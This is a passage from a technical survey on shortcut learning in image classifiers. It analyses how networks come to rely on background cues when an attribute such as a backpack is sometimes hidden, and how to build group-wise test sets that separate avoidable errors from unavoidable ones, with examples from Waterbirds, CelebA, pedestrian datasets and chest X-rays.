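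Suppose the cue weight reaches ln 9, about 2.2, before the attribute weight has moved much. The classifier then gives 90% probability to the label the background suggests. Its loss on a common case has dropped from 0.69 to 0.11, leaving little to gain, while its loss on a rare case has risen to 2.30. The 3,600 visible common cases now push the attribute weight with a force of 3,600 × 0.1 = 360, and the 400 visible rare cases push with 400 × 0.9 = 360. The total of 720 is 36% of the force at the start. The common cases still contribute as much as the rare ones to learning the attribute, because each rare case counts nine times as much but there are nine times as many common cases.

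Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derived a general formula for this slowdown. They assumed that one part of a network already makes the best possible prediction from the cue and that the rest still outputs roughly zero. The gradient on the attribute's inputs is then 4*p*(1 − *p*) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.36 at *p* = 0.9, as in the example, and about 0.04 at *p* = 0.99.

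The 600 hidden rare cases contribute a larger total gradient (540) than the visible ones, but they show no backpack or bare back that could explain their labels. In the two-weight classifier, they only stop the cue weight from growing further. A large network can also memorise them by tying the label to a particular coat or an accidental arrangement of pixels. It can memorise the 400 visible rare cases in the same way. As it does, their gradient disappears, which removes most of the training signal for learning what a backpack looks like.

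Memorising rare cases also lets the network's confidence in the background climb past 90%, because a memorised rare case no longer holds the cue weight down. At 99% confidence, the visible common cases exert a force of only 36, compared with 396 from the 400 visible rare cases if the network hasn't memorised them yet. The rare cases then provide nearly all of the remaining signal, but they are also the images the network is memorising.

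If it could not memorise images, the two-weight classifier would eventually reach the combined rule. Its attribute weight keeps growing because that always lowers the loss on visible images, while the cue weight settles at ln 9 because of the hidden images. Once the attribute weight exceeds the cue weight, the model classifies the visible rare cases correctly. The failure lasts only if there is another cause, such as an attribute that is harder to extract from pixels than the cue, or a limited number of images.

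Experiments by Qiu and colleagues, which used strings of +1s and −1s instead of photographs, are consistent with this account. In one set-up, the label was the product of the values at 10 positions and the cue was the product of the values at 4 others. The two agreed 90% of the time. The networks saw fresh examples at every step, so memorising could not help them. Simpler or more reliable cues made the networks slower to learn the feature that defined the label, but they still learned it eventually, even when the cue and label agreed 99% of the time. When the researchers limited the amount of data, slower learning also led to worse final performance.

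Two of their results need adjusting when the attribute is hidden in some images. First, the trained networks still used the cue after they had learned the true feature. In their analysis, this happens because training is finite, and the best cue weight would shrink to zero as the network became certain of the true feature. With hidden attributes, the best weight would not shrink to zero, because guessing from the cue still reduces the loss on those images, however well the network recognizes visible backpacks.

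Second, the order of learning depended on the type of function. The networks clearly learned the cue first when both features were products, but they learned the cue and the true feature together when the features were "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one piece at a time. The pattern described above, in which the cue is learned early and the attribute late, is therefore common but not universal.

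### Features that are easier to extract

In the two-weight example, the model receives both features directly as inputs, at the same scale. In a photograph, the campus fills most of the frame, while the backpack may cover only a few hundred pixels and vary in colour and shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates two properties that this comparison combines. **Predictivity** is how often a feature alone gives the right label. **Availability** is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

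The researchers generated data in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability separately. Every example had a core feature and a shortcut feature. These were two correlated numbers, each clustered around one value for the positive class and around its opposite for the negative class. The distance between the clusters determined how predictive the feature was. The researchers then multiplied each number by an amplification factor and embedded both in a 100-dimensional vector. A larger factor made a feature more available without making it more predictive.

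Because the two features carry partly separate information about the label, even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the data, should use the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore compared each network with it. They measured each classifier's reliance on the shortcut, meaning how much more closely its decisions on a grid of 900 test points followed the shortcut than the core feature. A network's *shortcut bias* is its reliance minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Likewise, the fair benchmark in the backpack example is the combined rule, not a classifier that ignores the background.

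When the core feature and the shortcut both had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. In runs where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification, the bias towards the shortcut grew with network depth. Networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than linear ones.

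An image version of the experiment is closer to the backpack example. The core feature was the colour of a square, the shortcut was the colour of a circle, and the researchers varied the circle's size. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if that colour was less reliable than the square's.

They also offer a theoretical explanation based on the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. For very wide networks this kernel stays nearly constant, so training can be analysed mathematically. The theory predicts that a two-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) will be more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of its class centres from zero.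 A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 0.85 to μ = 1.04, so the network should be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available as the other. Linear networks do not show this bias toward more available features.

The derivation relies on an approximate kernel and tightly clustered data, and the two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives. The derivation is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size in a real network.

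For a test on photographs, the researchers drew training sets from Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell sharply, and much faster than a Bayes-optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour made the networks rely more on the bird. These changes had similar effects on a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection.

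The contrast between a small object and a large background carries over to hidden attributes, but the noise does not, because the core feature in the synthetic data is present in every example and equally noisy in all of them. The shortcut in those experiments was also never more predictive than the core feature. In the backpack data, the attribute's predictivity is 0.7 over all images and the cue's is 0.9, so the cue is more predictive even before availability is considered. Among visible images alone, the attribute's predictivity is 1, and that is where the excess reliance described in the paper would do harm.

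### When the attribute is the noisier guide

Earlier work had found that standard training often produces useful internal features even when the network's final answers follow the cue. This suggested that an engineer could keep the network, retrain only its last layer on a small set of images in which the cue and the label aren't correlated, and recover most of the lost accuracy. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) studies when this works if the core feature doesn't fully determine the label.

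In their model the label is a linear function of the core feature plus noise with variance η²_core. During training, the cue is a copy of the label plus noise with variance η²_cue, and after deployment only the noise remains. The lowest training loss for a linear network comes from a mixture in which the core feature has weight

α = η²_cue / (η²_core + η²_cue)

and the cue has weight 1 − α. If the core noise has three times the variance of the cue noise, α is 0.25. Predicting the label from such a mixture in the new place requires scaling the core part up by a factor of four, and that amplifies the now useless cue by the same factor.

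Ye and colleagues proved that when core noise is lower than cue noise, the error after retraining approaches at most (1 + η²_core/η²_cue) times the best possible error, so it is never more than about double. For core noise higher than cue noise, they proved a lower bound that can grow with the same ratio, and in that case even a large retraining set can't repair the features.

They tested the prediction by flipping labels. Their Dominoes images have a photograph on top that defines the label and a handwritten digit below that serves as the cue. When the photograph was less noisy than the digit, standard training improved accuracy after last-layer retraining by up to 6.7 percentage points over the pretrained network's original features. As the photograph's noise grew relative to the digit's, the gain became a loss of up to 12 points. On Waterbirds, where the background disagreed with the label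 5% of the time, training became harmful once noise in the core feature, the bird, reached 6%.

Their remedy, also called Freeze then Train, starts from a pretrained network and has two stages:

1. Run principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the network's features for the training images. Keep the top components as a fixed part of the new feature set (a quarter of it in the main experiments). This step doesn't use the labels, so a strong cue can't displace the attribute for being the better predictor.
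2. Train a second copy of the network on the labels to supply the remaining features, with the first part frozen.

The last layer is then retrained on data without the correlation, as before. In the theoretical model, this reaches the best possible error for almost any noise levels, provided that the frozen part is large enough. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds in percent, all after last-layer retraining:

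| Core noise | Standard training | Freeze then Train, a quarter frozen | Frozen features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The groups here depend on the background alone, so the figures aren't comparable with the worst-group scores quoted earlier. In the last column, features trained without bird labels did slightly better than the mixture at the higher noise levels, so much of the benefit may come from pretraining on ImageNet. That is encouraging for birds, which are common in ImageNet, but less informative about detecting a faint strap on a pedestrian in a low-resolution image. On CelebA the method's advantage was small (93.1% against 92.4% at 10% noise).

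Like core noise, a hidden attribute makes the attribute rule less accurate. That rule is wrong on 30% of the backpack images and the cue rule on 10%, which is the unfavourable order in this theory. But core noise consists of flipped labels scattered over images that clearly show the core feature. Hidden images have correct labels, and the uncertainty is confined to them. A network could in principle recognise these images, for example by the face, and treat the remaining 40% as free of noise. The theory assumes the same noise everywhere, so it may be too pessimistic about backpacks. Last-layer retraining also can't recover an attribute that the image doesn't show, and on hidden images without the correlation, no method can do better than 50%.

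### The first epochs

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyses the beginning of training in a wide two-layer network whose inputs are the sum of a core feature, a cue and random noise. In the first steps, the network behaves almost like a linear model. The core feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length times the number of examples in the class. The cue's contribution grows with its squared length times how many more examples have the cue in that class than in the other.

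For backpacks on campus, these counts are 5,000 for the core feature and 4,500 − 500 = 4,000 for the cue. If the two features were equally strong and every image showed the attribute, the backpack would have the head start. But only 2,000 of the carriers have their backpack in view. Replacing 5,000 with 2,000 gives the cue the same two-to-one lead as in the two-weight classifier, although this goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the core feature is always present. When the attribute is sometimes hidden, a classifier can learn a cue first even if the cue is no easier to extract.

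The second result limits how much the core feature can contribute to the output when the nearly linear phase ends. The limit depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio *R*, which is its variation from image to image divided by its strength. For examples in the majority group, the core feature's contribution is at most about √2 × *R*_cue/*R*_core. If the cue's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the bound is 0.14, on a scale where the labels are −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues add that the network has fitted most examples through the cue by the end of this phase, and that it tends to overfit small minority groups later.

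The bound holds only if the rare cases' share of the data approaches zero as the dataset grows. In the backpack example, that share stays at 10%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the outcome.

In the main illustration, a small network was trained to sort handwritten digits into five classes, and 99.5% of the training images in each class had that class's colour. Up to the second epoch (pass through the training data), the network's output depended almost entirely on colour. Networks trained to the end scored 20.1% on average, about the same as guessing among five classes, and 0% on the worst group.

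They also found a less artificial case in a subset of ImageNet, where a network trained from scratch had learned to use green leaves as a cue for insects by the eighth epoch. Heat maps indicated that it still relied on the leaves at the end of training. It classified 96.0% of all test images correctly but only 80.8% of the frogs in the minority group.

When a network learns the cue first, its outputs separate common cases from rare ones, which helps in finding the rare ones. This separation is less useful when the attribute is sometimes hidden. A person with a backpack off campus gets a low score whether the camera is behind them or in front of them, so any scheme that reweights images by their early errors will treat the 400 informative images and the 600 uninformative ones alike. The separation itself may also be unreliable. On Qiu and colleagues' harder datasets, where the cue and core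 feature were similarly complex, the cases identified early as rare overlapped poorly with the truly rare ones.

### What large clusters do to a trained network

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use the neural tangent kernel to study both early learning and why the cue's influence lasts, which a theory of the first epochs alone doesn't explain. They treat the training images as a mixture of clusters, with common cases in large clusters and rare cases in small ones. The kernel breaks the network's output into patterns called eigenfunctions, and the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where *t* is training time, η the learning rate and λ the pattern's eigenvalue. In a linear network, patterns that line up with large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

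For the finished network they derive how much each cluster contributes to the output. With cluster centres at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from zero, a cluster with share π of the data has the weight

*w* = π / (*S* + π)

where *S* is the average variance within the clusters. In the backpack data, carriers on campus are 45% of the images and carriers elsewhere 5%. If *S* is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about five. If *S* is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Cluster size matters after training only because images within a cluster vary, and real photographs vary a lot.

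Puli and colleagues, whose simulation appeared in the first section, attribute the reliance on other cues to log loss, which tends to favour the largest possible margin, the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. They proposed penalising large outputs to counter this tendency. But Lim and colleagues show that under a very strong penalty, the linear network's decision boundary approaches the one squared error would produce, which still depends on cluster size, so the preference for large margins can be at most part of the explanation.

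However, their argument lacks a comparison with a Bayes-optimal classifier. The weights above belong to the best linear rule under squared error, so they describe how a limited model rationally uses the data. The missing comparison also explains how linear networks can depend on shortcuts here but show no shortcut bias in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, which subtracts the optimal reliance before measuring bias.

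In the backpack example, the result depends on the choice of model. With hidden attributes coded as zero, the best linear rule under squared error gives the attribute a weight of 0.48 and the cue a weight of 0.65. The rule therefore follows the cue whenever the two disagree, and it gets all 400 visible rare cases wrong. The two-weight classifier with log loss uses the same inputs and would eventually get all 400 right. Some of the failure in a squared-error analysis of a linear network may therefore come from the analysis itself, so it isn't enough to show that a deep network trained with log loss would fail in the same way.

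The derivation also assumes that the labels are almost separable, so that each cluster has its own label. Images that hide the attribute violate this assumption. A carrier and a non-carrier who both face the camera on campus look alike, so their clusters have the same centre but opposite labels. Lim and colleagues note that features distinguishing nearby clusters have small eigenvalues, so networks learn them slowly. Hidden attributes are the extreme case, because no feature distinguishes the clusters.

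The evidence from real photographs is suggestive but weak. The researchers trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, then defined a "shortcut label" to describe its test predictions, which was "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. The network's predictions matched this label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82% of the time. On CelebA the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The researchers also measured how well each label aligned with the top eigenfunctions. On Waterbirds the shortcut label scored 0.015 higher, with a reported spread of 0.045 over five runs. A small advantage was to be expected, since they had chosen the label to fit the network's behaviour.

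### Small objects as a partial test

All of these theories place the core feature in every image. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, come closer to partial visibility with objects that are present but small. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs along their bounding boxes, filled the holes with a program that paints in plausible background, and pasted the objects back at three sizes. Some objects returned to their own background and others went onto the background of another class. These are the accuracies in percent for objects in the centre of a picture 224 pixels wide:

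| Network | Background | Object 56 pixels wide | 84 pixels | 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | own | 45.8 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-50 | another class | 11.8 | 23.4 | 55.9 |
| ConvNext-Base | own | 59.6 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| ConvNext-Base | another class | 20.2 | 50.8 | 67.4 |

For ConvNext-Base, a wrong background lowers accuracy more as the object shrinks, by 12, then 24, then 39 percentage points. For ResNet-50 the drop grows from 17 to 39 points and then shrinks to 34, probably because accuracy on the wrong background is already so low that it can't fall much further. The relative drop in accuracy increases for both networks as the object shrinks. ResNet-50 keeps 77% of its accuracy on the wrong background with the largest objects and 26% with the smallest.

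In a second analysis, Fatima and her co-authors compared whole classes by removing the objects from the photographs and measuring how often ConvNext-Base still named the right class. It did so more often for classes whose objects tend to be small and off-centre, but they call the correlation "rather weak", and classes also differ in how hard they are to recognise.

This supports only the modest claim that a network relies more on the background when less of the object is visible. It doesn't show that small objects in the training data cause a learning failure, because the main test used networks already trained on ordinary photographs, where the object's box fills about half of the frame on average. A Bayes-optimal classifier would also give the background more weight when the object is hard to make out, so without that comparison we can't tell whether the networks' reliance on it is a mistake.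 Small objects are also still visible, so the results don't cover attributes that are completely hidden, such as a backpack behind its owner.

Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from every combination of object size, position and background. For the smallest centred objects, accuracy rose to 62.3% on the original background and 54.6% on the substitute, which cut the gap from 34 points to 8. This suggests that most of the dependence on background was avoidable even for small objects, unless the network learned the substitute background as a second cue. Each object class seems to have been paired with one fixed substitute background class. If the pairing was the same in the training and test images, the network could have narrowed the gap this way without learning to recognise the object.

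## Measuring errors on rare cases, with and without the attribute in view

A network that uses only the background makes 1,000 errors on the 10,000 backpack images of the previous section. Of these, 400 are avoidable because the person's back is in view, but the overall accuracy of 90% does not show this. Measuring avoidable and unavoidable errors separately requires a test set with every combination of attribute, cue and visibility, which gives eight groups.

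### Building the test set

The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the attribute, the suspected cue and the visibility rule before looking at any predictions.
2. Have annotators record the cue and the visibility from the image alone. For hidden images, take the attribute's value from another source, such as a second camera.
3. Collect the same number of images for each of the eight groups. This means searching for the rare ones, such as backpacks seen from behind away from the campus.
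4. Match the groups on other properties that make an image difficult, such as distance from the camera.
5. Leave out anyone who appears in the training images.
6. Report the accuracy of each group with its sample size.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly advises developers working with tissue images to mark the relevant subsets of the test set, evaluate each one separately and keep the metadata that identifies it.

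A group can score lower simply because its images are harder, so matching is necessary. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) audits chest X-ray models and matches groups by sampling the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group. On the fifth step, Li and colleagues criticise the pedestrian dataset PETA because its random split can put images of the same person in both the training and test sets.

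Even without a second camera, the four groups in which the attribute is visible are worth collecting. They can be labeled from the image alone, and they are the ones that reveal a learned shortcut.

### Reading the scores

These are the scores, in percent, of the three rules from the previous section. The cue rule uses only the background. Where the backpack is hidden, the attribute rule guesses at random and the combined rule uses the background. "Average" is calculated using the proportions of the training data, and "worst group" is ordinary worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by attribute and cue but not by visibility.

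| Rule | Common, visible | Common, hidden | Rare, visible | Rare, hidden | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Attribute | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Combined | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 94 | 40 |

The rare-visible column separates the cue rule, which has a learned shortcut, from the two rules that don't. Ordinary worst-group accuracy pools rare-visible and rare-hidden images, so the combined rule loses points for errors that no classifier could avoid without losing accuracy on common cases. Some faulty networks score higher than the combined rule on this measure. For example, a network that guesses at random on hidden images and gets only 75% of the rare-visible ones right scores 60%, compared with 40% for the combined rule.

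Worst-group accuracy also depends on camera placement. If the share of images in which the attribute is visible rose from 40% to 60%, the combined rule's worst-group accuracy would rise from 40% to 60% without any change to the classifier. Adding visibility to the group definition and still reporting the minimum doesn't help, because the combined rule then scores zero. It is better to report rare-visible accuracy separately.

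A network can score low on rare-visible images for reasons other than the background. Suppose it ignores the background but fails to recognise one in five small or unusual backpacks and bare backs. It scores 80% on both common-visible and rare-visible images. A network that scores 100% on common-visible images and 80% on rare-visible ones probably relies on the background, so the two scores should be compared. The rare-visible score should also be split into backpacks off campus and bare backs on campus, because a network that tends to answer "no" can do well on the bare backs and badly on the backpacks.

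The hidden columns help check the annotation. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for a share *q* of the people who face the camera on campus. If nothing in the image distinguishes carriers from non-carriers, the classifier is right about a share *q* of the carriers, who are common cases, and 1 − *q* of the non-carriers, who are rare cases. These two scores add up to 100%, as they do in each row of the table. A sum well above 100% suggests that some "hidden" images contain evidence, perhaps a strap that the annotators missed or a second cue such as a textbook under the arm.

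A test set with equally large groups distorts the overall average. The attribute rule and the combined rule would both average 75% on it, although the combined rule is far more accurate on the training distribution. To estimate accuracy in the town, the engineer has to weight each group's score by its share of real images, which for the combined rule gives 0.36 × 100 + 0.54 × 100 + 0.04 × 100 + 0.06 × 0 = 94%.

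### How many images are enough

Only 4% of the backpack images are both rare and visible, so a random test set of 1,000 contains about 40 of them. If the classifier gets 32 right, its measured accuracy is 80%. The usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

*a* ± 1.96 √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *n* = 40, this gives 80% ± 12 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 65% to 90%. Even a classifier that gets all 40 images right could have a true error rate of about 7%. If 20 of the images show a backpack and 20 show a bare back, the interval for each group is about ±18 points at 80% accuracy.

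Comparing two classifiers on so few images is also difficult. Suppose a new version corrects four of the eight errors and makes no new ones, raising the score from 80% to 90%. If the two versions were equally good, each of the four changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The chance that all four would be of the same kind is 12.5%, so the higher score is weak evidence of an improvement.

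An interval of ±5 points at 80% accuracy requires about 246 rare-visible images, and a random sample would need about 6,150 images to include that many. Collecting 250 images for each of the eight groups requires only 2,000. The formula assumes independent images, so ten frames of the same pedestrian count as little more than one.

Errors on rare cases also have to be measured on images the network wasn't trained on, because a network that has memorised its rare training images will classify them almost perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the usual way on Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was at least 99.9% on the training images, far higher than on the test images.

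### What Waterbirds and CelebA measure

Both benchmarks cross the label with one cue: bird type with background in Waterbirds, and hair colour with gender in CelebA. The smallest CelebA group consists of 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks on the average loss with a strong penalty on large weights, and with early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. These are the test accuracies in percent:

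| Training on the average loss | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the training data are fitted | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |

On CelebA, the penalty raised average accuracy by one point and lowered worst-group accuracy by three points. An engineer who chose between these networks by average accuracy would pick the one with the penalty.

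Neither benchmark's groups record whether the attribute is visible. This matters little in Waterbirds, because every image contains a bird, so the worst-group score is close to a score on rare cases with the attribute visible. Waterbirds is therefore a fairly clean test for a learned shortcut, but it can't show what a classifier does when the evidence is missing. Foliage may have covered part of a bird in the original photograph. The birds come from CUB, which marks visible body parts, so an analyst could use those marks to check whether partly covered birds account for some of the errors.

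Hair is more often hidden, for example under a hat. If hats or tight cropping hid the hair of 10% of the blond men, a network that classified all of these men as dark-haired would lose 10 percentage points of accuracy on its worst group without misclassifying any visible hair. CelebA has a separate label for hats, which could serve as a rough substitute for a visibility field.

A visible attribute can also make the shortcut much weaker. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) first trained on their own version of Waterbirds with 500 rare cases, and accuracy hardly differed between the groups. When they cut the rare cases to 100 of the 5,000 images per class, the gap between the best and worst groups grew to 24 points for one type of network and 42 for another. A good result on Waterbirds may therefore be weak evidence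 about backpacks, where the network cannot learn from the attribute in most images.

### Viewpoint and occlusion in pedestrian data

Researchers studying pedestrian images recorded visibility earlier than most. In RAP, Li and colleagues' 2016 dataset of people in a mall, annotators marked whether each person faces the front, back, left or right, which side of the body is covered, and what covers it. Li and colleagues labeled every image independently. They objected to the labeling of PETA, another dataset, in which all images of a person have the same attributes whether or not the attributes are visible.

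To isolate the effect of viewpoint, one study removed all occluded images, trained simple linear classifiers on the rest and tested each viewing direction separately. Hats and objects held in the hand were easiest to recognise from the front, backpacks and long hair from behind, and things carried on the upper arm from the side. Across all attributes, front and back views were easier on average than side views.

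RAP's scores for front views need careful interpretation because its labels are image-level. If a classifier predicts "no" for a hidden backpack, the prediction should count as correct on RAP, but it would be an error under PETA's person-level labels.

Some of the 5.6% loss on occluded images, mentioned in the first section, may come from unfamiliar pictures rather than missing evidence, because Li and colleagues trained those classifiers only on unobstructed images. An image can also count as occluded when a desk covers the person's legs but the backpack is in full view. To use such data for the eight groups, an engineer has to combine viewpoint and covered body part into a separate visibility value for each attribute.

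A classifier could do some of this sorting. On unobstructed images, Li and colleagues recognised the back view with 90% accuracy and the side views with about 85%. That is accurate enough to find candidates for the rare-visible group, but a person should confirm them. RAP also records the camera scene of each image, which could serve as a cue. Li and colleagues didn't analyse scene together with viewpoint or occlusion, so their results measure the effect of visibility but don't show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut.

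Newer work has extended such tests to drones. Mbongo, Hambarde and Proença (2025), in *When Gender is Hard to See*, combined two datasets into a collection of about 638,000 images, with distances of up to 120 metres, and trained a network to classify people as male, female or unknown. These are the percentages of women and men it recognised correctly:

| Dataset and camera position | Women | Men |
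|---|---|---|
| DetReIDx, 30° angle, up to 20 m away | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| DetReIDx, 30° angle, 40 to 80 m away | 75.1 | 81.4 |
| DetReIDx, 60° angle, up to 20 m away | 88.5 | 91.8 |
| DetReIDx, 60° angle, 40 to 80 m away | 65.1 | 82.1 |
| DetReIDx, overhead, up to 20 m high | 94.6 | 88.2 |
| DetReIDx, overhead, above 80 m | 70.2 | 86.3 |
| AG-ReID.v2, up to 20 m away | 93.2 | 76.1 |
| AG-ReID.v2, more than 40 m away | 94.7 | 61.9 |

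Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with distance. At 30°, it recovers to 83.6% for women beyond 80 metres. The direction of the errors also differs between the datasets. As distance grows, the network mainly misclassifies women as men in DetReIDx, but misclassifies more men as women in AG-ReID.v2. The network could be relying on different shortcuts for each dataset when the evidence is weak, but the test can't confirm this because Mbongo and colleagues didn't test combinations of distance and a cue such as clothing.

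One reported failure case resembles a rare-hidden image. When the picture showed only the lower body, in shorts and sneakers, the network tended to classify women as men. The network is meant to use clothing, hairstyle and accessories as evidence, and it receives text about these features along with the image, so the scores may not reflect the image alone.

The "unknown" label is meant to prevent forced guesses, but the data include few examples of it. The male and female images add up to 638,227 out of a stated total of 638,372, so at most 145 images can be labelled "unknown". The figures in the table come from a cut-off on the probability of "female", so they don't show how often the network predicted "unknown" when it should have.

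### Chest drains and hidden stratification

The best-known medical example of a subgroup on which a classifier fails is pneumothorax without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The paper uses the term **hidden stratification** for unrecognised subsets within a class that affect a model's training or performance.

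A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labeled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. The network therefore did worse on patients without a drain, who were untreated and most needed a diagnosis.

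These three figures are slightly inconsistent. If they all use the same negative images, the overall AUC must be the weighted average of the other two, which is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The paper doesn't explain why the reported overall AUC differs. The gap between the two subgroups is large enough that its direction is almost certainly right, but its exact size is less certain.

The paper also reports the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct, as 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. If both figures count the same false alarms, this comparison exaggerates the problem, because cases with drains are four times as common. Even a network that detected both equally well would then have a value of only about 0.69 without drains. AUC doesn't depend on how common a subgroup is, so it is better evidence here.

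*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tests more directly whether the network used the drain, which a lower AUC alone doesn't prove. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax detection performance differed between men and women, and drains were not equally common in both. On CheXpert, the difference in performance was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001) but not when the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. The non-significant result doesn't show that the gap disappeared, but comparing men and women without this balancing would have missed a likely cause.

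None of these comparisons accounts for visibility. A pneumothorax without a drain may be too faint to see on a frontal image, and missing it is then closer to an unavoidable error. Visibility can also affect the cases with drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* notes that some positive labels in ChestX-ray14 belong to images taken after treatment. If the air is already gone, the drain may be the only remaining evidence for the label, and a network that uses it is scored as correct.

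One remedy is a test set such as SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax, in which a radiologist has outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel, so each was visible to at least that radiologist. With a drain label added to each image, researchers could measure accuracy on visible, untreated cases. These correspond to images of a backpack seen from behind, away from the campus.

### Looking for failing groups when the cue is unknown

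Someone has to suspect a cue before they can define the eight groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find subgroups. Experts can list and label the important ones in advance, but may forget some. A reviewer can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook rare ones. An algorithm can group the images, and a person then interprets the result.

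One study tried a simple way to group images automatically. It took the numbers from the network's last internal layer for all test images of one class, used k-means clustering to group images with similar numbers, and compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate subgroups that a radiologist had already labeled.

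*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the internal numbers used in such clustering may not contain the property that explains the errors, because training encourages networks to ignore variation that doesn't help with the task. Dividing the data by metadata avoids this problem but can only find properties that were recorded. Both methods can miss visibility. Encoding whether a person faces the camera doesn't help a network that relies entirely on the campus, and most datasets don't record this information.

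#### ShortcutProbe

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features that lead a network to make the same prediction on images from different classes. If the network predicts "backpack" both for a student with one and for a student without one, the features the two images share may be a shortcut. The method needs labeled images that the network hasn't trained on, but no labels for the shortcut.

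Within each class, the method sorts these images by loss, splits them into a high-loss and a low-loss half, and keeps the most confident predictions from each half. The network represents every image as a vector **v**. The method then learns a matrix *A* with *K* columns and projects **v** onto the space they span:

*P* **v** = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ **v**

It adjusts *A* until the network's last layer gives the shared answer from the projection alone, while a second term keeps the projection close to **v**. Finally, it retrains the last layer to classify the full vectors correctly and the projections badly, by minimising the loss on the vectors divided by the loss on the projections.

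Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. On CheXpert, where the groups combined diagnosis, race and gender, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%.

Much of this improvement doesn't depend on finding the shortcut. Retraining the last layer on the same held-out images, with class labels only, already gave 90.3% on Waterbirds, 72.2% on CelebA and 72.7% on CheXpert. Zheng and colleagues also found that their method still helped when they replaced the learned projection with a random one. The results are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weaker evidence that *A* represents the actual cue. The method also doesn't name *A*, so a person still has to work out whether it stands for lawns, lecture halls or something else.

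Hidden attributes create a further difficulty, which the experiments don't address. The combined rule answers "backpack" for everyone who faces the camera on campus, whether or not they have one. ShortcutProbe would therefore detect the campus as a shortcut even though this classifier makes no avoidable errors. The high-loss half of each class would consist entirely of images where the attribute is hidden, because the combined rule has almost no loss on the others. Retraining would discourage a guess that is reasonable for the training distribution, and the engineer would not be able to tell that the network already recognised visible backpacks. Using only images where the attribute is visible avoids this, but somebody has to annotate visibility first.

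#### Grouping maps of where the evidence lies

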